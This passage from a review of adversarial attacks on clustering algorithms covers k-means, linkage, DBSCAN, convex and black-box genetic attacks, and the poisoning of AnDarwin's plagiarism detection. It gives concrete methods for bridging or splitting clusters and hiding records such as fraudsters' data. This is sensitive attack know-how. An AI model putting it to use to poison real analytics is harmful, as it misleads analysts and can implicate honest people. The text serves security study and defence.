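A second theorem concerns an attacker whose distance measure is off by up to ζ. Its proof concludes that the distance from y to the second centroid minus the distance from y to the first is greater than a negative number. But y spills over only if this difference is negative, and a number greater than −5, for example, could be −3 or 10. The proof therefore does not rule out spill-over, but does not establish it either.

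### Results with k-means and Ward linkage

Chhabra and colleagues tested k-means on measurements of wheat seeds and of hand postures, and Ward linkage on pairs of handwritten digits from two collections, UCI and MNIST. The counts include the altered point:

| Algorithm | Data | Points | Changed cluster | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | wheat seeds | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
| k-means | hand postures | 400 | 5 | 1.3% |
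| Ward | UCI digits 1 and 4 | 363 | 24 | 6.6% |
| Ward | UCI digits 8 and 9 | 354 | 21 | 5.9% |
| Ward | MNIST digits 1 and 4 | 400 | 11 | 2.8% |
| Ward | MNIST digits 2 and 3 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

With k-means, the attack moved one unaltered seed and four unaltered hand postures to a different cluster. K-means misplaced more points than that without any attack. There are 70 seeds of each variety, but the original clusters had 79 and 61 members, so at least nine seeds were already in the wrong cluster. At least nine postures were too, since there are 200 of each kind and the original clusters had 209 and 191 members.

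The counts are larger for Ward linkage probably because it never undoes a merge. If the altered point changes which of two branches a third branch joins, every point in the third branch moves with it. In k-means, moving one of n points shifts a centroid by an amount proportional to 1/n, and only the points in a thin strip along the boundary change clusters.

But the tests can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, because no data set was tested with both algorithms. The seeds have 7 features and the postures 9, while the images have 64 or 784, which gives the attacker many more values to adjust. The Ward results also vary widely, from 2 to 24.

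k-means can lose a whole group as well if two clusterings are almost equally good. Suppose there are ten points at 0, ten at 9.9 and ten at 20. With k = 2, the best clustering puts the middle group with the left one, because it is slightly closer. If the attacker moves one of the middle points from 9.9 to 12.9, the mean of the middle group rises to 10.2 and the group is now closer to the right one. In the best clustering, and also with Ward linkage, all ten join the right group, nine of them without having moved. (If k-means starts from the old centroids, it stays near the old clustering.) So the small counts for seeds and postures are not an upper limit for k-means.

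The same three researchers had earlier tried a cruder attack in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019). They altered five images of a 1 or a 4 at once, and all five changed cluster under k-means, Ward linkage and two other algorithms. They did not check for outliers or count spill-over points. They also allowed changes of up to 40 to pixels that range from 0 to 16, so it is unsurprising that the images changed cluster.

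### A centroid that keeps moving

Points planted at a fixed position p cannot pull a centroid beyond p, no matter how many there are. But some systems update a centroid whenever new data arrive, so an attacker can choose each new point based on the centroid's current position. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied this for a detector that looks for attacks on a web server. The detector accepts a request as normal if it lies within a radius r of the mean of earlier requests, and it updates the mean with each request it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a request that lies outside the radius.

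His best strategy is to send a request exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts it, the centre moves a little, the edge moves with it, and he sends the next request from the new edge. Kloft and Laskov derived how far the centre moves, in units of r, after i such requests:

| Situation | Displacement |
|---|---|
| The detector remembers all requests, starting with n | at most ln(1 + i/n) |
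| It keeps a fixed weight of n requests | i/n |
| As in the second row, but the attacker sends only a share ν of the traffic | at most ν/(1 − ν) on average, for any i |

In the first case, the k-th planted request moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius, so k requests move it by at most ln(1 + k/n) radii. Moving it three radii therefore takes at least 19n requests. In the second case, each request moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so 3n requests are enough. A detector that forgets old data can adapt to real changes in traffic, but an attacker needs far fewer requests to move its centre.

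The third bound comes from two opposing effects on the centre. If the centre has moved by D, the attacker pushes it forward by ν/n per request on average, and normal traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These cancel when D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however many requests he sends.

That assumes that the detector accepts all normal requests. As the centre moves, it may start to reject some of them, and they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a detector that stops learning and returns to a safe state once its share of false alarms exceeds a limit α. The bound then becomes

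(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, only slightly more than before.

A test of the theory used 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. An attacker who controlled all new traffic had to replace at most 35% of the original training points. If he had to compete with normal traffic, he needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, according to the third bound. The attack that required 15.2% failed in simulation with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

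These bounds apply to a single centroid with a fixed radius, not to k-means. The radius has to be fixed because an attacker could otherwise poison it too, as Kloft and Laskov (2012) note in the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. But an analyst who reruns k-means every week on the latest data gives an attacker a similar chance to adapt.

### How far can a point move without changing the clusters?

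Zheng and Li approached the problem from the other side and looked for alterations that leave a clustering unchanged. They used convex clustering, which groups the points whose individual centroids coincide. For points xᵢ on a line with centroids yᵢ, it minimises

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² + γ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

The first term keeps each centroid near its point, and the second pulls the centroids together. The analyst sets γ and the weights wᵢⱼ. Unlike k-means, the problem has a single solution, so the starting position doesn't matter.

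Zheng and Li derived a condition that guarantees unchanged clusters. With two clusters and all weights equal to 1, the condition is that, after the alteration, γ is at least the largest distance between two members of a cluster divided by the cluster's size, and less than the distance between the two means divided by the total number of points.

In their example, the points 0, 2, 10 and 14 form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}. If the attacker moves the point at 10 anywhere between 8.8 and 22.7, some γ still satisfies the condition. If the analyst keeps γ at 2.5, the range shrinks to 9–19. If the attacker moves the point to −4, it joins 0 and 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so clusters may survive even if it fails.

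They also took the petal widths of 100 flowers from Fisher's Iris data, a standard test set, and shifted five of the values by the same amount. The clusters stayed the same for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster, so at least one of them was a spill-over point. Petal width runs from 0.1 to 2.5 cm in the full data set, so an attacker who had to stay within that range could not have used a shift of 4.30.

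Convex clustering is also less affected by the distant point that makes k-means fail, because the number of clusters is not fixed and a point pulls on the others with the same force at any distance. For points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with γ = 1 and equal weights, the centroids of the two groups are at 4 and 8. If the attacker plants a point at 100, they move to 5 and 9, and the planted point forms a third cluster with its centroid at 94.

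The attacker can instead plant two points at 6. They pull the left group up and the right group down until all eight centroids coincide at 6, forming one cluster. With k = 2, k-means would keep the real groups apart.

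## How can inserted points merge or split clusters in linkage and density methods?

Planted points change k-means clusters by shifting their means. Single linkage and DBSCAN instead join points that lie close together, so an attacker can merge two clusters by laying a row of points across the gap between them, each close enough to the next. Such a row is called a bridge, an idea that Biggio and colleagues trace to Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

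### What a bridge costs

Suppose an analyst cuts a single-linkage dendrogram at a height of 0.3, so that any two points within 0.3 of each other are in the same cluster. Two clusters are 1.0 apart at their closest points. Adding two evenly spaced points between them leaves gaps of 0.33, which are too wide, but adding three leaves gaps of 0.25, and the clusters merge. The number of points needed depends only on the width of the gap and the joining distance, so three are enough whether each cluster has ten records or a million. In k-means, by contrast, a single distant point has to lie farther out to merge larger groups.

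Three points are also enough for DBSCAN with a radius of 0.3 and MinPts = 2. Each planted point has a neighbour within the radius, so it is a core point. With these settings, DBSCAN finds the same clusters as single linkage cut at 0.3, except that it treats isolated points as noise. HDBSCAN\*, a successor to DBSCAN that adapts the radius to different parts of the data, also mimics single linkage when minPts is 1, according to *Sonic*.

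A larger MinPts can increase the number of points an attacker needs to build a bridge. With MinPts = 3, the three-point bridge still works, because each planted point has a neighbour on both sides. With MinPts = 5, the three points are no longer core points and the bridge fails. The attacker could restore it by placing points at most 0.15 apart, so that each has two neighbours on either side, but this takes six points.

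Clumping points in the middle of the gap takes fewer planted points. If the edges of the clusters are at 0 and 1, planted points at 0.25, 0.49, 0.5, 0.51 and 0.75 are all core points, so five are enough. Fewer than five can't work, because the chain needs a core point near the middle of the gap, where no real point is within its radius, so all five points within that radius must be planted. By the same reasoning, MinPts = 10 requires ten planted points. This higher setting gives more protection, but it also makes DBSCAN treat any genuine cluster with fewer than ten members as noise.

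An attacker who can't add records may be able to bridge two clusters by altering existing records. *Sonic* illustrates this with three groups of points that HDBSCAN\* separates correctly. After the attacker alters two points in one group, the algorithm merges two of the groups.

### Fringe clusters

A small group can also hide in a large one by moving a single record closer to it. Suppose ten fraudsters' records form a tight group 0.4 away from a cluster of honest customers. Single linkage with a cut at 0.3 puts them in a separate cluster. If one fraudster shifts his record 0.1 towards the customers while staying within 0.3 of an accomplice still linked to the rest, all ten join the customers' cluster, even though the other nine records haven't changed.

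According to Dutrisac and Skillicorn, these fringe clusters form because illegal activity makes people's records unusual, while their efforts to look normal keep the records from being too unusual. They said that many mainstream algorithms, including those based on distance and convexity, can't detect such clusters.

### How clusters split

A planted point can create a link between two real points, but it can't remove one. As long as the analyst keeps cutting at 0.3, injection can merge single-linkage clusters but never split them. The same is true of the core points in a DBSCAN cluster, since a core point remains one however many neighbours it gains. (A border point may switch to another cluster.)

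Inserted points can also cause single-linkage clusters to split, if the analyst lowers the cut to undo a merge. To separate the two clusters joined by the three-point bridge, the analyst has to cut below 0.25, which also breaks up any real cluster whose parts are connected only by a link between 0.25 and 0.3. If the attacker uses 19 points, spaced 0.05 apart, the analyst has to cut below 0.05 and may break up much of the real data.

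Deleting a record can split a cluster if that record was the only link between two parts. *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (2025) describes an extreme case for single linkage, in which n points lie on a line and each gap is slightly wider than the one before. If the analyst asks for two clusters, single linkage cuts the last gap and separates only the last point from the rest. Deleting any interior point leaves a gap about twice as wide as the others, and the cut moves there. Averaged over all possible deletions, the clusterings before and after deletion differ in about n/2 points. The paper also shows that the effect can be much smaller in data with a strong cluster structure.

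### Why complete linkage needs a different attack

Single linkage is the easiest linkage method to attack because it measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of points alone. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and planted points can't bring two real points closer together. If the analyst cuts the dendrogram at a height of 0.3, no two points in a cluster can be more than 0.3 apart, so a bridge of planted points can't join clusters across a gap of 1.0, however many points it contains.

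The attacker can still change the order of the merges. In the earlier example with points at 0, 2, 5 and 9, complete linkage joins 5 with 9 and produces {0, 2} and {5, 9}. Now the attacker plants a point at 3.8:

1. The closest points are now 3.8 and 5, so they merge first. Then 0 and 2 merge, as before.
2. The farthest members of {3.8, 5} and {9} are 5.2 apart, while those of {0, 2} and {3.8, 5} are only 5 apart.
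3. The algorithm therefore joins {3.8, 5} with {0, 2}, and the real point at 5 has changed sides.

The planted point didn't bring 5 closer to 0. It merged with 5 and thereby increased the distance to 9.

A distant point can also merge two groups if the analyst fixes the number of clusters at two. With real points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, complete linkage merges the two groups if the attacker plants a point beyond 22. For k-means, the point must be beyond about 25.1.

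Complete-linkage clustering can be poisoned even though its farthest-pair rule prevents long bridges. In *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*, Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) devised an attack specifically for this method and found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

### Searching for the best bridge

In their 2013 experiments on single linkage, Biggio and colleagues calculated the damage that a single planted point would do at every position in a test set of 100 points in the plane. The damage was greatest between clusters that were already fairly close together. Finding good positions by random trial would have required a very large number of runs, because the clustering must be run again for each position.

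This suggested a shortcut. To get k clusters, the analyst cuts k − 1 links in the dendrogram. The attacker only considers k − 1 candidates, one on each of these links, and adds the best one. He then repeats the procedure with the new clusters. Such a search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. Biggio and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the candidates:

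- **Bridge (Best)** runs the clustering with each candidate in turn and keeps the one that changes the clusters most, as measured by the distance d.
- **Bridge (Hard)** assumes that a candidate will merge the two clusters on either side of it, and calculates d on that assumption. This favours bridges between large clusters and avoids the k − 1 extra runs.
- **Bridge (Soft)** also avoids the extra runs, but gives every point a degree of membership in each cluster, based on how close it is to the cluster's members.

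The third method addresses a weakness of greedy search. If joining two large clusters takes three points, the first may have no visible effect, so Bridge (Best) instead selects a point that merges two small clusters immediately. The third method uses degrees of membership, so the first point already makes a small difference.

One baseline inserted points at random within the range of the data, and another drew k − 1 random points at each step and kept the most damaging one.

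### What happened to the clusters

The attacks ran on three kinds of data, five times each with different random samples:

- The artificial data were 80 points in two banana-shaped groups, which the analyst divided into four clusters. The attacker added up to 20 points, or 20% of the total.
- The malware data were 475 samples described by six features. The attacker added up to 25, or 5%.
- The digits were 990 images of a 0, 1 or 6, with 330 of each. The attacker added up to 10, or 1%.

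The artificial data ended up in about 7 to 14 clusters, depending on the method, and the malware data in about 20 to 25 with the two most effective methods. However, the number of clusters is a poor measure of damage. When the attacker added random points to the malware data, the number rose steadily, but only because each added point formed its own cluster, while the real samples stayed in the same clusters.

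Two other measures ignore the planted points. *Split* counts how many final clusters contain members of an original cluster, and *merge* counts how many original clusters have members in a final one. A value of 1 means no damage. The averages at the end of each attack were:

| Attack | Artificial: split / merge | Malware: split / merge | Digits: split / merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
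| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |

(The paper's formulas define both measures as the maximum over all clusters. But a maximum would be a whole number in each run, and five whole numbers can't average 1.15, so the values are probably averages over clusters.)

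Random points did some damage in two dimensions, where a point can easily land between two clusters. Purely random points failed completely on the malware and digit data. Picking the best of several random points merged some malware clusters but had no effect on the digits, because a random 784-pixel image is extremely unlikely to fall between two real ones.

The bridges did the most damage on the digits. Adding two images, 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters to 100, the maximum the experiment allowed. Each digit was spread across about 34 clusters on average, probably because images of the same digit are not very close to one another in so many dimensions. A point in the middle of the shortest link between two digits halves that link, so the analyst has to cut below half its original length to keep the digits apart. If most links within a digit are longer than that, the cut splits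 the digit into many clusters.

The fragments were almost pure, with a merge value of only 1.02. After the attack, the clustering no longer gave a useful summary of the data, but someone who looked at a few images from each of the 100 clusters could still sort most of the digits correctly.

The paper reports about nine malware clusters before the attack in its description of the set-up, but three in its discussion of the results. Nine fits the other figures much better. Each original cluster ends up split across 2.76 clusters on average, so nine would give about 25 pieces, close to the reported number of final clusters, while three would give only about eight.

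### How realistic were the tests?

The attacker in these experiments had perfect knowledge, including the rule for cutting the dendrogram. For the digit test, Biggio and colleagues used only images close to the average 0, 1 or 6, so that each digit would form its own cluster at the start. For the malware test, they simplified an existing system by keeping only the first of its two clustering steps and replacing its original algorithm, BIRCH, with single linkage.

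The cut, on the other hand, favoured the defender. After each planted point, the algorithm chose the number of clusters that brought the result closest to the clustering before the attack. A real analyst has no clean clustering to compare with, so given the same planted points, he would recover the original clusters no better and probably worse, at least if he had to choose from the same range of cluster numbers.

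This rule also helps to explain why splitting outweighed merging, because it lowers the cut whenever fragments are closer to the original than a merged cluster would be. An analyst who always cut at the same height would have seen only merging, so the high split values don't show that bridges mainly split clusters in practice.

Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker must be able to create a real record whose features match the best position for an inserted point. This was easy in their tests because an attacker can directly change a pixel value or the number of web requests. It may be much harder if the features are complicated functions of a program's code. Researchers have since adapted the bridging attack to Malheur, an open-source tool for analysing malware.

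### Hiding 3s among 6s

The same paper tested an obfuscation attack with 100 images of a 3, in addition to the 330 images each of a 0, 1 and 6. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the cluster of 6s and the other clusters to stay the same. He moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, which blends the two images pixel by pixel. He could move each image by a distance of at most d_max. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so a completely black image and a completely white one are 28 apart.

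For small values of d_max, the cluster of 3s began to break into two or three pieces but remained separate from the 6s. At a d_max of about 3 to 4, the attack worked almost perfectly, and the algorithm found three clusters, one of which contained both the 3s and the 6s. In the paper's example, the altered image still looked much like a 3.

Beyond 4, the attack became less effective. The number of clusters went back up to four, and some of the altered 3s separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues explain that at 3 to 4, some of the 3s lay between the two groups and connected the others to the 6s. The attack moved every image as far as it could, so with more freedom to alter records, it moved these 3s in among the 6s and left a gap behind them.

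The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that a better attacker would move a few 3s to the right places and leave the rest unchanged. If this worked, most of the records the attacker hides would be unaltered, and checking those unaltered records for changes would find nothing.

### Bridging apps in DBSCAN

Biggio and colleagues thought that algorithms based on averages or density might resist poisoning better than single linkage, though not necessarily obfuscation. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* (Crussell and Kegelmeyer, 2015) showed that density clustering was vulnerable to bridges too. The target was AnDarwin, a tool Crussell had helped develop to find Android apps that people had copied to collect the advertising revenue. AnDarwin had searched for copies among 265,000 apps from 17 app markets.

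AnDarwin groups similar apps with DBSCAN. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one author has probably copied from another. An attacker who merges the clusters of two honest developers can therefore make them look like plagiarists. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the attacker wants the tool's users to waste time on false alarms or stop trusting the tool.

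The tool represents each app as a set of features, each standing for a group of similar pieces of code. It measures the similarity of two apps with the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T.

To build a bridge from app A to app B, the attacker starts with the features of A and gradually replaces them with those of B. With six features per app and T = 0.5, two planted apps are enough:

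| App | Features | Similarity to the app above |
|---|---|---|
| A | a b c d e f | – |
| First planted app | a b c d u v | 4/8 |
| Second planted app | a b u v w x | 4/8 |
| B | u v w x y z | 4/8 |

If each step replaces a share x of the features, the similarity between successive apps is (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T). Replacing all the features takes 1/x steps, and the last step arrives at B itself, so the attacker needs

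(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

planted apps, rounded up. This is an upper bound, since a bridge between apps that already share features can be shorter.

The formula holds for MinPts of 2 or 3. For larger odd values, Crussell and Kegelmeyer place the planted apps closer together, so that each has (MinPts − 1)/2 neighbours on either side. In the formula, they replace T with its root of that order, which is √T for MinPts = 5. The results for some example settings are:

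| T | MinPts 2 or 3 | MinPts 5 | MinPts 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 94 |

Taking the root is slightly inaccurate because Jaccard similarities don't multiply along a chain, but an exact calculation gives the same numbers after rounding up. The apps at both ends of the bridge also have to be core points. According to Crussell and Kegelmeyer's *Supplementary Material*, this takes at most 2 × MinPts additional apps.

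If B has many more features than A, the attacker first adds features of B without removing any of A's. With T = 0.5, each planted app can have twice as many features as the one before, so four planted apps are enough to go from 100 features to 1,600. The number of apps needed for this step grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of B's size to A's.

The planted apps have to be real apps that a market will accept, but they don't have to do anything useful with the borrowed code and may never use it. AnDarwin analyses code without running it, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer say makes the attack feasible.

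### The damage to AnDarwin

Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly selected clusters with 1,394 apps in total. They merged the clusters pair by pair, using up to about 1,200 planted apps, and compared nine ways of choosing which clusters to merge next, including random, nearest first and largest first.

They report that even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy fell especially fast when the attacker started with the clusters that contained the most original apps. That makes sense because merging two clusters of 20 apps by honest developers puts 40 apps under suspicion, while merging two pairs affects only four.

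The apparent damage depends on the measure used. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, changed much more under the attack than adjusted mutual information did. Zheng and Li later found a similar difference for convex clustering.

A bridge can also accidentally touch a third cluster and merge it with the other two. Crussell and Kegelmeyer checked for this by adding the bridges one at a time and counting the clusters after each. Every bridge merged exactly two clusters. They attribute this to the sparse data, since unrelated apps share few features. In denser data, accidental merges could reduce the number of bridges an attacker needs.

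In *How to trick the Borg*, Sabottke, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how people and algorithms discover attacks on a real website. They observed 65 security analysts at work, ran DBSCAN on the same kind of problem, and then evaluated two attacks on DBSCAN and a defence.

### Finding the planted apps

AnDarwin's users could make bridges more expensive by raising T or MinPts. At MinPts = 5, for example, raising T from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the length of the longest bridge from 5 apps to 37. But a higher T also means that a copy has to resemble the original more closely to be detected, and a higher MinPts means that small groups of copies disappear. Crussell and Kegelmeyer concluded that changing the settings gives the defender only limited protection. (Another option is to change the algorithm itself, as Jiang et al. (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Density Clustering*, did with a modified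 DBSCAN.)

Crussell and Kegelmeyer instead tried to remove the planted apps. They trained a classifier to recognise them by several measures of how much of an outlier each app is. The defender can produce examples of planted apps for training by attacking his own data, but he has to guess how many clusters the attacker has merged. To test the effect of a wrong guess, the researchers divided the data into two parts, trained the classifier on one with a presumed number of merges and tested it on the other with the actual number.

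The guess mattered little as long as it was too low rather than too high. A classifier trained on only five merges almost completely restored the accuracy of plagiarism detection, which suggests that planted apps resemble one another enough for a few examples to suffice. The remedy was less stable after many merges when the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps.

In these tests, the simulated attacker chose clusters the same way as the real one. A defender is unlikely to know the attacker's method, and Crussell and Kegelmeyer left it to future work to train the classifier on one merge order and test it on another. The attacker could also change the planted apps, for example by clumping them in the middle of a bridge, so that they no longer resemble those the classifier was trained on.

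## How much must the attacker know, and does neural clustering resist better?

To build a bridge, an attacker has to know that the target algorithm joins nearby points, and at what distance. Outsiders often don't know which algorithm an analyst uses or its settings. But they may be able to run it, for example by uploading data to a service that returns clusters, or run a similar algorithm on their own computers. A black-box attack uses only the results of such runs to find harmful changes.

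### Why gradients don't help

Attackers who target neural-network classifiers usually follow a gradient. Because the network's output changes smoothly with its input, they can calculate which way to change each pixel to raise the error fastest.

Most clustering algorithms have no such slope. Suppose the attacker moves the point at 2 to the right in the earlier example of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The best k-means clustering with k = 2 stays the same until the point passes about 5.9 and joins the right-hand group. The distance d jumps there but is constant on either side, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to move the point.

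*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) suggests that this may be why so few researchers have studied attacks on clustering. An attacker can instead use trial and error, changing the data, running the clustering, measuring the difference and trying again. The single-point attack of Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra already worked this way.

### A search that needs only the output

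The attacker in Cinà and colleagues' version sees the whole data set and chooses which records to alter. He may change each value by less than a limit δ. He doesn't know the algorithm or its settings, but he can submit data and see the resulting clusters. He looks for a table of changes ε that minimises

φ(C(X), C(X + ε)) + λ ‖ε‖₀ ‖ε‖∞.

X is the original data, C(X) is its clustering, and φ is the similarity of two clusterings. Cinà and colleagues use adjusted mutual information (AMI) for φ, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for two that agree no more than by chance. The second term penalises conspicuous changes, since ‖ε‖₀ is the number of altered values and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest alteration. They set λ to 1/(255nd) for n records with d features, so the penalty is the share of values altered times the largest alteration, divided by 255. If the attacker alters a few images out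 of many, the penalty is tiny and mostly decides between alterations that do about the same damage.

The search is a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly varies earlier attempts:

1. Start with one random table of changes, run the clustering and score the result.
2. Pick one of the tables tried so far, with a probability proportional to e^(−score), so that tables with lower (better) scores are likelier.
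3. Take the latest table and, most of the time, replace most of its values with those of the picked one.
4. Add random noise to about 5% of the values, set about 0.1% to zero and clip any that exceed δ.
5. Run the clustering on the altered data, score the new table, keep it and return to step 2.

Genetic algorithms usually maintain a large population and score every member in each round. This one adds a single candidate per round, so each round needs only one query. The main experiments used 110 queries. To manage with so few, Cinà and colleagues estimate the centroids of the cluster they are attacking and the cluster they want its records to join, and let each feature change only in the direction from the first centroid to the second.

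Cinà and colleagues prove that the search almost surely reaches the best possible alteration if it runs for long enough. This holds because random changes can eventually turn any table into any other, and the search never discards the best one it has found. Random guessing has the same guarantee if the attacker keeps his best guess, so the theorem doesn't establish how fast the search is. In one experiment, even the smallest attack altered 8 images with a total of 6,272 pixels, and 110 trials can explore only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The shortcut also rules out some alterations, so the best remaining one may do less damage, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge.

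### What 110 queries achieved

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of data, always altering the records closest to the cluster they should join:

- **Clothes.** They moved some of 800 images of ankle boots towards 800 images of shirts, from the FashionMNIST collection. The targets were k-means, Ward linkage and spectral clustering, which groups points by a representation computed from their pairwise similarities.
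- **Photographs.** They moved aeroplanes and then frogs towards cars, from the CIFAR-10 collection. A neural network trained beforehand first turned each photograph into a list of features, and the same three algorithms then grouped these.
- **Texts.** They moved posts about baseball towards posts about gun politics, from the 20 Newsgroups collection. Here the targets were two ensembles, which run k-means or spectral clustering several times and keep the result with the highest silhouette.

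AMI fell in every case as the attacker altered more records or altered them more strongly. k-means held up better than spectral clustering on the clothes, and the gap was wider on the photographs. The ensembles, which usually withstand random noise better than single runs, also lost much of their accuracy. But the strongest attacks were very large. On the clothes, the attacker altered up to 60% of the boots, or 30% of all the data.

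The searches did about equal damage whether φ was AMI, the adjusted Rand index or the distance d. Cinà and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't see the target's data but had 1,600 other images of the same kinds of clothes. The alterations prepared on those images still lowered the quality of the target's clustering.

A direct comparison with the earlier single-point attack gives clearer numbers. Both attacks altered one record. The table shows how many records changed cluster, with the number of altered features in brackets. The new attack's figures are averages over 20 runs:

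| Target and data | Earlier attack | New attack, same limit | New attack, half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, MNIST digits 2 and 3 | 2 (413) | 12 (30) | 12 (151) |
| Ward, MNIST digits 1 and 4 | 11 (152) | 12 (75) | 9.1 (117) |
| Ward, UCI digits 1 and 4 | 24 (14) | 24 (7) | 24 (13) |
| k-means, wheat seeds | 2 (7) | 2 (3) | 2 (3) |
| k-means, hand postures | 5 (9) | 5 (1) | 5 (1) |

The first row shows that Ward linkage is more vulnerable on the digits 2 and 3 than the earlier tests suggested. It seemed almost unaffected in those tests because the search missed a better alteration. With k-means, the better search moved no more records than before, as one would expect if a single point can barely shift a centroid.

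The earlier attack also produced some images with pixels brighter than the format allows. When Cinà and colleagues clipped those pixels to the valid range, the count for the UCI digits fell from 24 to 21.

### Replacing the target with a faster stand-in

Running the target 110 times is feasible with 1,600 records, but the time for one run of density clustering can grow with the square of the number of records. *Sonic*, a 2024 preprint published in *Information Sciences* in January 2026, describes a way to avoid most of this work. The attacker usually controls only a few records, so the distances between all the others stay the same from one trial to the next.

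Sonic therefore replaces the target with FISHDBC, an approximate version of HDBSCAN\* that can add new points to an existing clustering without starting again. It processes the untouched records once and saves the result. For each trial, it adds the altered records to a copy of the saved state and reads off the new clusters. The rest is a genetic search like that of Cinà and colleagues, except that the random changes move records towards their nearest neighbours in the clusters under attack, which tends to create bridges. (As printed, the formula charges a penalty of 0.1 for every altered value. An attack that altered more than ten values would then score worse than doing nothing, so the experiments probably used a share instead of a count.)

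With 4,000 MNIST digits, Sonic was 27 times faster than the same search run directly on HDBSCAN\* when the attacker altered 1% of the records, and 8 to 10 times faster at 10%. On features from CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 84 times faster at 1% and 22 times faster at 10%. The advantage shrinks as the share of altered records grows, because Sonic has to reprocess those records in every trial. It disappears with fewer than about 500 records or 200 features.

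The faster search did about as much damage as the direct search. With 1% of the digits altered, it lowered the AMI of HDBSCAN\* to 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the direct search. The *Sonic* preprint names the share of altered records as what matters most for the digits and the clothes, but the journal version names δ. Both versions also say that altering many records slightly works better than altering a few strongly, which fits only the preprint's claim.

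### Which algorithms the changes carry over to

An attack transfers if changes designed with one algorithm also harm another. This matters to an attacker who can't query the target at all. *Sonic* tested it by applying the changes found with FISHDBC to six algorithms. The table shows the AMI between the clusterings before and after the attack, so lower values mean more damage. The smaller attacks allowed changes of up to 0.2 per value and the larger ones up to 0.5:

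| Target | Digits, 1% altered | Digits, 10% | Texts, 5% | Texts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The first three methods all join points through chains of neighbours, so a bridge that works on one is likely to work on the others. The digits form only two clusters, 0s and 4s, so one successful bridge puts nearly everything into a single cluster and takes AMI close to zero. This may be why DBSCAN and single linkage score the same for both sizes of attack. The paper's table of quality on clean data covers only HDBSCAN\* and FISHDBC, so DBSCAN and single linkage may instead have grouped the digits poorly even before the attack.

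The small attack on the digits barely affected complete, average and Ward linkage. Their AMI of 0.69 under the larger attack also indicates a modest change. If two clusters start out equal in size and 7% of all records switch from one to the other, AMI is 0.69. The attacker had altered 10%, so there may have been no spill-over points.

Some of this resistance arises because the search used the wrong stand-in. With 10% of the texts altered, the search lowered AMI to 0.58 when it ran Ward linkage directly, compared with 0.93 when it used the stand-in. An attacker targeting Ward linkage therefore has to know or guess that the analyst uses it, and would need an equally fast stand-in for it to save time. The stand-in's settings also matter. When FISHDBC imitated DBSCAN or single linkage instead of HDBSCAN\*, the AMI of HDBSCAN\* on the texts stayed at 0.96.

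Sonic's attacker never has to query the target. However, the paper assumes that the attacker sees all the data and knows how the target works, which is needed to choose a suitable stand-in for it.

### Deep clustering

Ordinary clustering works poorly on raw images, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, so that similar images have similar representations. Early methods then grouped these representations with an ordinary clustering algorithm. In many recent methods, the network itself outputs the probability that an image belongs to each cluster.

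Contrastive clustering, a popular approach, makes two copies of each image and randomly crops, flips or recolours them. It trains the network to give both copies similar representations and the same cluster, and to give different images different representations.

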